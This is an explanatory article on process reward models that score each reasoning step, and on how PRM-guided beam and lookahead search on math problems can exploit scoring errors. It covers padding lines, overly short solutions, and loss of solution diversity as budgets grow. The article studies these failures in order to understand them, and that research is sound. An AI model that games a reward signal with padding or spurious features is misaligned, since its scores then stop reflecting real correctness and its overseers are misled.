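# Process reward models in step-by-step search, and how search exploits their errors

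## How step scores guide a search

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a language model's written reasoning. Researchers have developed PRMs mostly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer but cannot easily check the working that led to it. The scores can serve as a reward during training, so that the language model learns to write steps that score well. They can also steer a search when the language model is answering a question. The language model proposes several continuations of a solution, the PRM scores them, and the search procedure extends those with the highest scores and drops the others. PRMs make mistakes, and when one scores a poor step too highly, the search immediately keeps that step in place of a better one.

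### Why score the steps

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. Models do better on hard problems when they write out their working before the answer. For example, suppose a problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. A typical solution calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, multiplies out to 5x = 6x − 14 and arrives at 14. Each line of the solution is a step, and software splits the text into steps at line breaks. A prefix is the part of a solution from the first step through the current one. The generator is the language model that proposes the steps, and a verifier is any model that scores a partial or complete solution without access to the correct answer.

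One argument for scoring each step is that it gives a verifier more information to learn from. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) argues that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labeling a whole solution "wrong" provides little information. Labeling each step shows where the solution first went wrong.

Final answers also hide bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model only against final answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and let it answer by majority vote over 96 attempts. In 19.8% of the cases where its answer was right, human raters found at least one wrong step. (The raters disagreed a good deal: the figure runs from 7.9% to 31.7% depending on whether one rater or both must object.)

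Step scores are useful for search mainly because they are available before a solution is finished. The search can drop a bad start early and use the remaining computation on other attempts.

### The kinds of verifier

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from complete solutions. Its developers sample solutions from a generator, check each final answer by program, and attach a label y of 1 for right or 0 for wrong. They then adjust the model so that its output r, a number between 0 and 1, comes close to the label, usually by minimising

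$$-\left[\,y\log r+(1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right].$$

At test time, an outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a complete solution. A process reward model (PRM) can use the same training loss as an ORM, summed over the steps, with a separate label for each step.

An outcome-supervised value model (OVM) is trained on the same labels as an ORM but scores prefixes. Every prefix of a training solution gets the label of the whole solution, 1 if it ends correctly and 0 if not, and the model is trained to minimise the squared difference between its score and that label. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) explain why this works in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. If a prefix occurs in n training solutions and k of them end correctly, the score with the smallest total squared error is the average label, k/n, which is an estimate of the probability that a solution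 with this beginning will end correctly. For example, the best score for a prefix that occurs in ten solutions, three of them correct, is 0.3. Long prefixes rarely recur word for word, so in practice the model has to estimate from similar ones, and the quality of the estimate depends on the sampling.

The same trained network can be an ORM or an OVM, depending on which of its predictions are used. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to predict the outcome after every token, but used only its prediction at the last token. If they had also used the earlier predictions, it would have been an OVM.

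A generative verifier is a language model that writes a critique of the solution before it gives a score.

### Where step labels come from

No program can check a reasoning step the way one can check a final answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still lists getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for PRMs.

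The direct way to get step labels is to pay people to write them. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. Every step before the mark was labelled "correct", and every step from the mark onward "incorrect". This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions for their dataset, PRM800K. The solutions came from a generator based on GPT-4, and the problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. They mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, since the PRM had certainly missed a mistake in those.

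The cheaper method is the Monte Carlo rollout, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used to label steps without human annotators. To label a step, a language model called the completer finishes the solution N times from that point, and a program checks the N final answers. The soft label is the share that are right:

$$y_{\text{soft}}=\frac{\text{number of continuations with the correct answer}}{N}.$$

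The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation is right and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations of the fraction problem reach 14, the soft label is 3/8 and the hard label is 1.

Hard labels become more lenient as the number of continuations, N, grows. If the completer succeeds from a prefix one time in ten, that prefix has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of getting a hard label of 1 with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared rollout labels with their own marks on 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels matched the human marks 86% of the time at N = 4, and less often as N rose further. They still used hard labels with N = 8 and a 7-billion-parameter completer for their PRM.

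Rollout labels have since been used outside mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a PRM trained on such labels for writing software tests that expose bugs. The search keeps the three highest-scoring paths at each step. Human checkers corrected 46 of 450 step labels, about one in ten.

### "Is this step correct?" and "will this prefix succeed?"

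Human labels and rollout labels measure different things, even though they agree 86 or 90% of the time. A human judges whether a step is correct given the steps before it, while a rollout estimates whether a particular completer will reach the right answer from a given prefix.

A valid step can get a low rollout label if it makes the problem harder to finish. In the fraction problem, a generator that has written x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 might square both sides. The right answer still satisfies the new equation, and an annotator would have to accept the step as correct. But squaring turns a one-line problem into a quadratic with two solutions, 14 and 14/11, and a weak completer may make an algebra mistake or pick the wrong root, which lowers the step's label. Conversely, if the generator miscopies a number and a strong completer notices and corrects it, the wrong step gets a good label.

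Human labelling schemes have not fully separated whether a step is correct from whether it makes progress. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake to include both false statements and steps that one would have to undo to reach the correct solution. PRM800K has three labels: a "neutral" step is correct and reasonable, a "positive" step also makes progress, and everything else is "negative". Early in the labelling, solutions often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but brought them hardly any nearer to an answer. When Lightman and colleagues computed scores, they counted neutral steps as positive, which removed the distinction between the two.

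Both methods have more trouble scoring a step that only restates the question. The step is correct, so a person checking for correctness will pass it. As Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), a capable completer is as likely to succeed after the restatement as before it, so the rollout label does not change.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained on different labels. It tests each PRM on two tasks: choosing the best of eight solutions by a generator of the same size, on seven benchmarks, and finding the first wrong step in a solution, on the ProcessBench benchmark. The cleanest comparison uses one set of 860,000 samples labelled twice, once by rollouts and once by a large language model that judged each step's correctness. Rollout labels were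 slightly better for choosing solutions (65.9% correct against 65.3%) and clearly worse for finding errors (an average F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, of 40.1 against 46.5). The PRM trained on human labels from PRM800K was the best at finding errors, at 56.5, and chose correctly 64.9% of the time, though its training data also differed in size and origin. The differences in choosing solutions are too small to support a firm conclusion. The large gap in finding errors is what one would expect if rollouts measure something other than correctness.

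Yu and colleagues argue for guiding a search with a forward-looking score, which predicts where a prefix will lead, because a step's correctness is only indirect evidence of that. Setlur and colleagues agree that correctness is the wrong target, but want the score to measure how much a step changes the chance of success. Otherwise, a step that slightly harms a promising prefix can outscore one that greatly helps a less promising prefix. Lightman and colleagues preferred correctness because it rewards reasoning that people can follow and endorse. If only the final answer counts, the forward-looking score seems the more natural guide, but it is relative to one completer and may mislead when a different generator writes the steps.

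### Step-level beam search

The standard procedure keeps a fixed number of prefixes and extends them in rounds. Each round considers N candidates and keeps m of them, as follows.

1. Sample N first steps from the generator.
2. Score each of the N prefixes with the verifier.
3. Keep the m prefixes with the highest scores and discard the rest for good.
4. Sample N/m next steps from each surviving prefix, which gives N prefixes again.
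5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions are complete or the search reaches a limit on rounds, then choose among the finished solutions by score.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, set the limit at 40 rounds. In their paper, M is the number of continuations per surviving prefix, so N/M prefixes survive.

Here is one round on the fraction problem, with N = 8, m = 2 and invented scores.

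| Candidate first step | Sound? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Numerator x, denominator 3x − 7 | yes | 0.91 |
| B. Numerator x, denominator 7 − 3x | no | 0.88 |
| C. x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | yes | 0.86 |
| D. Denominator d, numerator (d + 7)/3 | yes | 0.84 |
| E. We want the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 | yes, but restates the question | 0.79 |
| F. The fraction is 2k/5k for some k | yes | 0.62 |
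| G. Numerator x, denominator 3(x − 7) | no | 0.52 |
| H. The numerator is 2 | no | 0.35 |

The search keeps A and B and drops C, D, E and F, all of which could have led to 14. F would have needed only two more lines. The generator now writes four continuations of A and four of B, so half of the new continuations build on B's wrong denominator. Suppose the continuations of A score 0.90, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.66, and those of B score 0.93, 0.92, 0.60 and 0.41. The search keeps the top two, both from B, so every remaining solution has the wrong denominator and leads toward 14/11.

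A viable prefix is one that can still lead to the correct answer. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, define it as a prefix of at least one complete solution that has the right answer. Taken literally, almost any prefix meets this definition, since a generator can always write that the last line was wrong and start again. The term is useful where such retractions are rare. In the example, the search lost its last viable prefix when two non-viable ones outscored every descendant of A in the same round. A wider beam protects against this because, with m survivors, m non-viable prefixes must outscore every viable one in the same round.

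At m = 1, the procedure becomes greedy search and has no such protection. Only A survives, all eight continuations extend it, and a single top-scoring mistake is enough to ruin the solution. Uesato and colleagues used greedy search with 96 candidates per step to produce training data.

When m = N, the search continues each prefix once and discards nothing. It produces N independent solutions, and the verifier's scores affect only the final choice among them. This is best-of-N, the usual baseline for judging whether selecting along the way helps. In early experiments by Uesato and colleagues, selecting after each step raised the final-answer error by 1–2% compared with selecting among complete solutions.

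Beam search and best-of-N generate about the same number of steps per round but finish with different collections of solutions. In the example above, all eight finished solutions descend from at most two first steps, whereas best-of-8 would have followed all eight first steps. This difference affects coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. Coverage limits how often a verifier can choose a correct solution, and a verifier may fall short of that limit. In the best-of-8 tests by Zhang and colleagues, coverage averaged 74.7%, while their rollout-trained PRM chose a correct solution 65.9% of the time and a majority vote did so 66.2% of the time.

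### From step scores to one score

To compare solutions, a search has to combine each solution's step scores r₁, …, r_T into one number, where T is the number of steps in that solution. The formula it uses is called the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min(r_1,\dots,r_T)$ |
| Product | $r_1\times r_2\times\cdots\times r_T$ |
| Mean | $(r_1+\cdots+r_T)/T$ |
| Sum | $r_1+\cdots+r_T$ |
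| Last step | $r_T$ |

Multiplying the step scores suits a PRM that estimates correctness, because the product can be read as the probability that every step is correct. Taking the minimum rates a solution only as high as its weakest step. Using the last step's score suits a PRM trained on rollout labels, because that score already estimates the success of everything before it. Snell and colleagues found that this method worked best for their PRM.

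The rules can rank the same two solutions differently. If one solution has four steps that each score 0.9 and another has ten steps that each score 0.95, the product ranks the short one higher, 0.66 to 0.60, and the other four rules rank the long one higher. An aggregation rule can therefore reward brevity or padding regardless of how good the reasoning is. With a strong PRM, the choice of rule may matter little. On 500 MATH problems, with 1,860 solutions to choose from for each, Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

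Some researchers add a vote across solutions. They sum the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and select the answer with the largest total, so five middling solutions that agree can outweigh one with a top score. Snell and colleagues call this "best-of-N weighted".

### Misranking and exploit

A misranking occurs when the verifier ranks a worse candidate above a better one, for whatever reason, as it did in the worked example when it ranked B, with its wrong denominator, above C. An exploit is a recurring feature of text that raises the score without making the reasoning more correct, so optimization favours it. Every exploit produces misrankings, but they can also have other causes.

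Joo and Klabjan write a verifier's score for a prefix τ as

$$\hat V(\tau)=V(\tau)+\beta(\tau)+\varepsilon(\tau),$$

where V is the true value, β a systematic bias that depends on the text, and ε random noise, independent from one candidate to the next. Either error can put B above C. An exploit belongs to β, as a bias that many texts share because they have a feature in common.

Showing that two candidates were misranked requires their scores and independent knowledge of which is better. For complete solutions, the final answer usually provides that knowledge, although wrong reasoning can reach a right answer. For prefixes, someone has to read the steps or run rollouts. The choice affects the ranking because reading checks whether the steps are correct, whereas rollouts estimate how likely they are to lead to a right answer. The squared equation in the fraction problem, for example, can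 deserve a high rank for correctness and a low one for its prospects.

Identifying an exploit takes more evidence than identifying a single error. Some feature of the solutions has to recur across problems, and adding it to a solution without changing the reasoning should raise the score. The feature should also appear more often in the selected solutions as the search grows stronger. Lightman and colleagues show a solution to a probability problem in which the generator counts five ways for two people to swap balls of the same colour when there are ten, and their PRM missed the mistake. Missing one plausible miscount is a verifier error, and also a misranking if a correct solution scored lower, but it isn't evidence that miscounting raises scores in general. The repetitive, nearly empty steps that Snell and colleagues saw at the end of some solutions after a search are better candidates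 for an exploit, because they share an identifiable feature that can be tested.

Over-optimization is the point at which further optimizing a score makes the true result worse. The evidence for it is a drop in accuracy as the search considers more candidates or selects more often. Such a drop is not enough to establish an exploit, because independent noise can also cause one when more bad candidates have a chance of a lucky score. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the accuracy of Lightman and colleagues' ORM fell slightly as the number of samples grew, while that of their PRM held steady. Finding out whether an exploit caused the ORM's decline would require reading the solutions it chose.

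## Beam search and lookahead search against one process reward model

In August 2024, Snell and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind published the first detailed report of a PRM-guided search whose accuracy fell as its budget grew. They ran best-of-N, beam search and lookahead search with the same PRM, generator and problems, so any difference in accuracy had to come from how each method used the PRM's scores.

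### Generator, verifier and budgets

The generator, PaLM 2-S*, came from Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family of language models and attempted 500 problems from MATH. A prompt with four worked solutions led it to write one step per line. The model was weak by later standards, and no search method raised its accuracy much above 40%.

The researchers first trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K, but dropped it because even best-of-N could easily exploit it. They suspected distribution shift, since the PRM had learned from solutions written by GPT-4 but had to score solutions written by PaLM 2. They give no accuracy figures for this trial and do not say which features of the text led the PRM to score solutions too highly. Their fix does not show whether distribution shift was the cause, because they changed both the source of the solutions and the kind of label.

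Another experiment in the paper supports their suspicion better. They trained a copy of PaLM 2-S* to revise its own earlier attempts. On those revisions, an ORM trained on the revising model's outputs beat the PRM trained on the original model's outputs. The PRM beat an ORM on the original model's solutions, so it seems to have lost its advantage on the revisions.

For the search experiments, Snell and colleagues trained a PRM on solutions from the generator, PaLM 2-S*. They sampled 16 solutions to each training question, used the same model to run 16 rollouts from every step, and trained another copy of it on the resulting soft labels. This matches the PRM very closely to the generator, but a search can still select text that PaLM 2-S* rarely writes and that is therefore rare in the PRM's training data.

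The budget N is the number of complete solutions, up to 256. Each method ended with the same vote, weighted by last-step scores. One version of beam search generated M = 4 continuations of each surviving prefix and the other generated M = √N, so the two kept different numbers of prefixes for most budgets.

| Budget N | Prefixes kept, M = 4 | Prefixes kept, M = √N |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 |
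| 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 256 | 64 | 16 |

At the smallest budget the first version is greedy search, and at a budget of 16 the two versions are identical.

### Accuracy by budget and by difficulty

With few generations, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget rose, and at large budgets it often fell below best-of-N.

These totals combine opposite trends on easy and hard problems. To measure difficulty, Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 solutions per problem, ranked the problems by the share of solutions that were correct, and divided them into five bins of about 100. An "easy" problem is one that PaLM 2-S* usually solves unaided. They then compared best-of-N with beam search with M = 4 at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

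On the two easiest bins, beam search got worse as the budget grew, but best-of-N did not. On bins 3 and 4, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest bin, no method made much progress.

With 100 problems in a bin, the standard error at 80% accuracy is four percentage points, so a slight decline in one bin could be chance. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, reports the same comparison on two more generators, PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-M, with broadly similar trends. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but all three generators belong to one model family and were tested on the same 500 problems.

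### Why easy problems suffer

Snell and colleagues explain the pattern by how much the search can still improve the generator's answers. On an easy problem, the PRM's judgements are mostly right, so more optimization mainly amplifies "spurious features", which correlate with high scores but not with correctness. On a harder problem, the generator rarely finds the right answer on its own, so the scores can guide it toward one. They are more cautious in the peer-reviewed version, where they refer only to "possible exploitation" on the easy problems.

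A search can go wrong even where its PRM is most reliable. Suppose that 80 of 100 candidate steps are sound and that the PRM nearly always scores sound steps above unsound ones. A search that keeps the top quarter will then choose among sound steps based on whatever else affects the score, such as phrasing. Accuracy falls only if a few unsound steps share the favoured feature and outscore the rest, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such a step. If one candidate in 200 is such a step, a round with 4 candidates has a 2% chance of including at least one, and a round with 256 has a 72% chance.

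Easy problems also leave beam search more room to lose accuracy than to gain it. If the generator solves a problem 80% of the time, about 205 of 256 independent solutions will be right, and a weighted vote will rarely fail, so beam search can barely improve on it. If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, only about 13 of the 256 will be right, and beam search has much more room to improve. A net loss would therefore show up mainly on the easy bins even if the PRM's errors did equal damage at every level of difficulty. This means the pattern is not evidence that exploits are more common on easy problems.

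Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, published later in 2024, replicated the comparison on MATH problems, with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct as the generator and budgets of up to 256 generations. Overall, beam search did much better than it had with PaLM 2-S*: with 16 generations it matched best-of-N with 256. But on the easier problems it again tended to do worse than best-of-N, and even worse than a plain majority vote, especially at large budgets.

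The Hugging Face researchers saw in the search trees that continuations of a single highly scored step could fill the whole search. How fast this can happen depends on the settings. With N = 256 and M = 4, one first step and its continuations can fill 1 of the 64 places in the first round, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and all 64 in the fourth. With M = √N, they can fill every place by the second round. All 256 final solutions then share a beginning, and if that beginning is wrong, their agreement in the final vote is not evidence that the answer is right. On an easy problem, independent solutions would have outvoted the mistake.

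Accuracy most likely falls as the budget grows because a scoring error promotes a bad step and the loss of independent solutions keeps the vote from correcting it. Loss of diversity alone does not explain the fall. With M fixed at 4, a takeover takes two rounds at a budget of 16 but four rounds at a budget of 256, so a larger search should lose its diversity more slowly. However, a larger budget also raises the chance that the pool contains an overrated step.

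Hugging Face tried a remedy it called Diverse Verifier Tree Search. It splits the search into N/M separate subtrees, each of which keeps only its own highest-scoring step, so no step can spread beyond its subtree. At large budgets this did better than ordinary beam search, with gains on the easy and medium problems. The result fits the diversity explanation but does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the change also weakens the selection for high scores by making each step outscore only the few others in its subtree.

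Adding random noise to the PRM's scores during beam search would help separate ordinary noise from systematic bias. If the added noise made the decline on easy problems much steeper, ordinary noise could explain the decline without exploits. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Snell and colleagues replaced a score p with 1 − p in 20% of cases, but only in best-of-N, to test whether a weaker verifier could still make a small model competitive with a larger one. Later work, including *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), examines more directly when extra search stops helping.

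### What the search wrote

Snell and colleagues attribute the shrinking returns from search to exploitation of the PRM. They cite as signs of this some solutions that end in repetitive steps with little information, and others that are only one or two steps long, which appear when the search over-optimizes.

One example of the repeated endings is beam search's solution to this problem: if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The solution is below, slightly condensed, with the PRM's score for each step.

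| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 dap is 7/4, or 1.75, yaps | 0.21 |
| 1 yap is 3/5, or 0.6, baps | 0.32 |
| We can plug these values in | 0.31 |
| 42 baps are 42/0.6, or 70, yaps | 0.60 |
| 70 yaps are 70/1.75, or 40, daps | 0.87 |
| The answer is 40 | 0.92 |
| "And we're done!" | 0.91 |
| "And that is our final answer." | 0.90 |

The text then repeats that 40 daps equal 42 baps and that it is done. No line after the answer scores higher than 0.92.

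The answer, 40, is correct, and most of the scores make sense as forecasts of a correct final answer. The first conversion is valid but scores only 0.21, presumably because PaLM 2-S* often made mistakes later in problems like this. The score rises as less work remains, and it barely changes at the third line, which doesn't advance the solution.

Even the high scores at the end are defensible. Like a step that restates the question, "And we're done!" doesn't change the chance of success, so a PRM trained on rollouts should still give about 0.9. The padding doesn't raise the score, and under the last-step rule this solution would have scored slightly higher if it had ended at "The answer is 40", so it is weak evidence for an exploit.

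In a second example, the problem is to find x in 441 + 2(21)(19) + 361 = x. The solution uses the square of 21 + 19 and reaches 1600 with a score of 0.95. It then adds "That's our answer" and repeats the result several times, with scores of 0.93 and 0.94. As in the first example, the repetition follows a correct answer and does not raise the score.

In a third example, the PRM makes a clearer mistake in the opposite direction, badly underrating correct steps. The problem asks for the point on the line y = −x + 6 that is equally far from (10, −10) and the origin. The solution correctly sets up the two distances and equates them, but the PRM scores these steps between 0.01 and 0.02. After the solution finds x = 8, the score is still only 0.12, although few completers would fail with only y = −8 + 6 left to work out. The correct answer, (8, −2), gets 0.36. Low scores do no harm if the competing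 prefixes score even lower, but when correct steps get 0.02, an unsound step that scores only 0.05 can displace them. The closing line, "That's correct", raises the score from 0.36 to 0.39. None of the other empty lines appreciably raises a score right after an answer, and a single rise of 0.03 could easily be noise.

All three solutions are correct, so they show what a search may write but not how it loses accuracy. Snell and colleagues don't report how often padding or very short solutions occurred, whether they became more common at larger budgets, or how often they appeared in ordinary samples. The comparison with ordinary samples matters because some of the filler seems to come from the generator rather than from the search. The copy of PaLM 2-S* that revises its answers also scatters "Right" and "That's correct" through its text, although no step-level search selected those lines.

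The very short solutions seem more likely to hurt accuracy. A competition problem usually takes more than a step or two, and skipping the working leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake. But without a count of how many were wrong, we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy they caused.

### Lookahead search

Beam search ranks each candidate prefix by the PRM's score for that prefix. In lookahead search, the generator first continues each prefix for up to k further steps, always taking the most likely next token and stopping early if the solution ends. The PRM scores the extended text, and the search uses that score to rank the original prefix. With k = 0, lookahead search is the same as ordinary beam search.

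Looking ahead should make errors easier to detect. In the fraction problem, the reversed denominator, 7 − 3x, is easy to overlook, but a few steps later it produces a numerator of 14/11, which a PRM should be more likely to score low. Snell and colleagues therefore expected a larger k to give better estimates of each step's value if the PRM was accurate.

They tested lookahead search with k = 3 on both versions of beam search and with k = 1 on the √N version. At equal budgets, it generally did worse than the other methods. In their 2024 paper, they suggest this is because looking ahead takes extra computation and exploits the PRM more strongly.

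The first explanation follows from how they counted the budget. Lookahead search generates up to k extra steps to score each step, so they counted a search with N candidates as N × (k + 1) samples. With k = 3, a budget of 256 therefore allows only 64 candidates per round, compared with 256 for beam search. This count is somewhat too high because lookahead stops at the end of a solution. For a six-step solution, looking three steps ahead adds 12 steps rather than 18, so lookahead search generates about three times as many steps as beam search, while the formula assumes four times as many.

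The second explanation is that lookahead optimizes the PRM's score more strongly and so exploits more of its errors. This is plausible because the score after a lookahead is closer to the last-step score that decides the final vote. The search can then keep a prefix because the PRM scores the text that follows it too highly.

The equal-budget comparison cannot separate these explanations because lookahead search both scores candidates differently and considers fewer of them. It would do worse if its scores were more misleading, or if they were better but not by enough to make up for the smaller number of candidates. Comparing the two methods at the same N would be more informative. With 64 candidates each, for example, lookahead would use 256 samples and beam search would use 64. If lookahead did better, its scores would be helping, and the extra samples they require would explain its worse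 results at equal budget. If it did worse, looking ahead would itself be doing harm.

Even if lookahead did worse at equal N, that would not prove exploitation. Lookahead follows only the generator's most likely continuation, so it can reject a good prefix because that one continuation contains a mistake. If exploitation were the cause, lookahead would end with solutions that score higher on the PRM but are less often correct. Snell and colleagues do not report the scores that would test this. In the peer-reviewed version, they kept the explanation based on lookahead's extra compute and removed the sentence that attributed its poor result to exploitation. They also added that lookahead might do better with larger budgets, or with a PRM trained on data from a tree search.

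### Choosing the search by difficulty

Snell and colleagues propose choosing the search method for each problem according to its difficulty and the available compute, which they call "compute-optimal" scaling. Within each difficulty bin, they found the best method on half of the problems, measured its accuracy on the other half, and then swapped the halves. In effect, the strategy uses best-of-N for most of the easy problems and beam search for the harder ones.

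With this rule, 16 generations per problem came close to the accuracy of best-of-N with 64. The first version of the rule sorts problems by how often the generator solves them, which requires knowing the correct answers. The second sorts them by the PRM's average score for the generator's solutions. It did about as well as the first at small budgets but lost some of its advantage at large ones.

The saving leaves out the compute needed to estimate difficulty. Both versions base the estimate on 2,048 samples per problem, 128 times the 16 generations that the search then uses. Snell and colleagues say they ignored this compute for simplicity. They note that a system could use the same samples for the search, but anyone who has already generated 2,048 solutions can choose among those instead. Training a model to predict difficulty from the question alone would take less compute, and they leave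 that to later work.

The second version also relies on the PRM to decide where the PRM is safe to use. If the PRM overrates wrong solutions to a hard problem, the problem will look easy, and the rule may assign it the method suited to easy problems. The rule can limit the damage from the PRM's scoring errors but doesn't correct them.

Later papers also adapt the search, but to different factors. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) argues that the best method also depends on the generator and the PRM, and notes that training a separate PRM for every generator to avoid distribution shift is expensive. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) observes that most methods give easy and hard questions the same budget. It treats dividing computation among questions as a bandit problem, in which a system uses the results of earlier attempts to learn which question to attempt next.

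## When wider search falls behind plain sampling

Snell and colleagues and Hugging Face compared searches by the accuracy of the final answer. When that answer is wrong, accuracy doesn't show whether the search dropped every correct solution along the way or kept one and then chose a wrong one. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) instead measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the solutions produced is correct. Beam search covered more problems than plain sampling when each method produced one solution, but fewer when each produced 32. A journal version, *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, followed in 2026.

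### Coverage from one to 32 solutions

The generators were two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and the problems came from GSM8K and MATH. Either an OVM or a PRM guided the search. At each step, the generator wrote eight candidates per surviving prefix, so a search that finished with 32 solutions ranked 256 candidates per step. In plain sampling, the generator wrote the same number of complete solutions independently, without a verifier.

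MATH grades its problems from Level 1, the easiest, to Level 5. With one solution per problem, search with the PRM beat plain sampling by 18.9 percentage points on Level 2. With 32 solutions, it trailed by 11.6 points on Level 1 and by 43.8 on Level 4. Search with the OVM did better but still trailed by 3.1 to 23.9 points. The deficits were larger on problems harder than those in the training data.

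Snell and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with search doing worse than plain sampling on easy problems and better on harder ones. Part of the difference comes from measuring coverage rather than voted accuracy. If 3 of 32 independent solutions to a hard problem are right, the problem counts as covered, but a vote will probably choose a wrong answer. On hard problems, coverage therefore credits plain sampling with correct solutions that often would not have changed its final answer. On easy problems, its coverage and voted accuracy are both high.

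The larger deficit on unfamiliar, harder problems has at least two possible causes. One is that PRMs score unreliably on reasoning unlike their training data, as Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*. Another is that harder problems leave fewer viable prefixes among the candidates, so a search could lose them more often even if the PRM ranked candidates as well as it does on easier problems.

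### What a finished solution costs

Counting only finished solutions leaves out most of what a search generates. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), a follow-up paper, gives coverage figures for Mistral 7B on GSM8K with search guided by an OVM. The last column below is a rough estimate based on the eight candidates per surviving prefix.

| Finished solutions | Coverage, plain sampling | Coverage, beam search | Plain solutions that would cost as much as the search |
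|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 8 |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 64 |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 128 |

With equal compute, one solution from search is compared with eight from plain sampling, and search's 22.5-point lead becomes a 9.3-point deficit. By this measure, search never had an advantage in coverage.

However, coverage overstates the accuracy of plain sampling, because a verifier still has to pick one of the eight solutions. To match the search's 75.4%, it would have to pick a correct solution on 89% of the covered problems. The rollout-trained PRM reached 88% in the best-of-8 tests by Zhang and colleagues, which used other models and benchmarks. The two methods may therefore be about equally accurate at this budget.

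In *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), beam search used 27,012 tokens on MATH, against 11,550 for best-of-N. With Qwen2.5-3B as the generator and a PRM from Skywork, beam search averaged 69.8% accuracy over five runs and best-of-N 65.2%. With Llama 3.1 8B, beam search did worse, scoring 56% against 62% for best-of-N. Neither result shows how accurate best-of-N would have been with as many tokens as beam search.

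### Selection failures and generation failures

To find out where failed searches lost the right answer, Yu and colleagues had the generator complete every candidate prefix, four times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. As with a hard label, a prefix counted as viable if at least one completion reached the right answer. A selection failure occurs when the search discards every viable prefix among the candidates, and a generation failure occurs when the generator writes no viable candidate. The fraction problem ended in a selection failure because two continuations of the reversed denominator displaced every continuation of the sound first step.

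Selection accounted for 77 to 89% of failures in OVM-guided search. Yu and colleagues did not report this breakdown for the PRM, which had larger coverage deficits.

These percentages probably overstate how often the verifier was at fault, because this rule is lenient. For a MATH search with 256 candidates per round, the test uses 4,096 completions. If each completion had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, no matter which candidate it came from, at least one would still be right 98% of the time. The search keeps one candidate in eight, so if only one candidate led to a right answer, it would be discarded seven times in eight. The test would then record a selection failure even though no candidate was better than any other.

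The test can also misclassify a selection failure as a generation failure. This happens when the search discards a promising prefix whose completions all happened to fail, and no other candidate passes.

A fairer baseline would be the share of selection failures when the search chooses at random from the same candidates. If choosing by OVM score lost viable prefixes nearly as often as choosing at random, the scores would be uninformative in those rounds, and if it lost them more often, the scores would be misleading.

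A correct final answer is also an imperfect sign of a viable prefix. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling* (2025) finds that correct answers reached through flawed reasoning are widespread under repeated sampling, beam search and tree search. Both coverage and the viability test count these solutions as successes.

### The cost of shared beginnings

Beam search would lose some coverage even if its verifier were unbiased. Suppose the verifier assigned scores at random. Each finished solution would be as likely to be right as a plain sample, but the solutions would no longer be independent. In a search that keeps 32 of 256 candidates each round, about a third of the surviving prefixes would lose all their continuations in the next round. After four rounds, only about 11 of the original 32 would still have descendants. The 32 finished solutions would therefore cover fewer problems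 than 32 independent ones.

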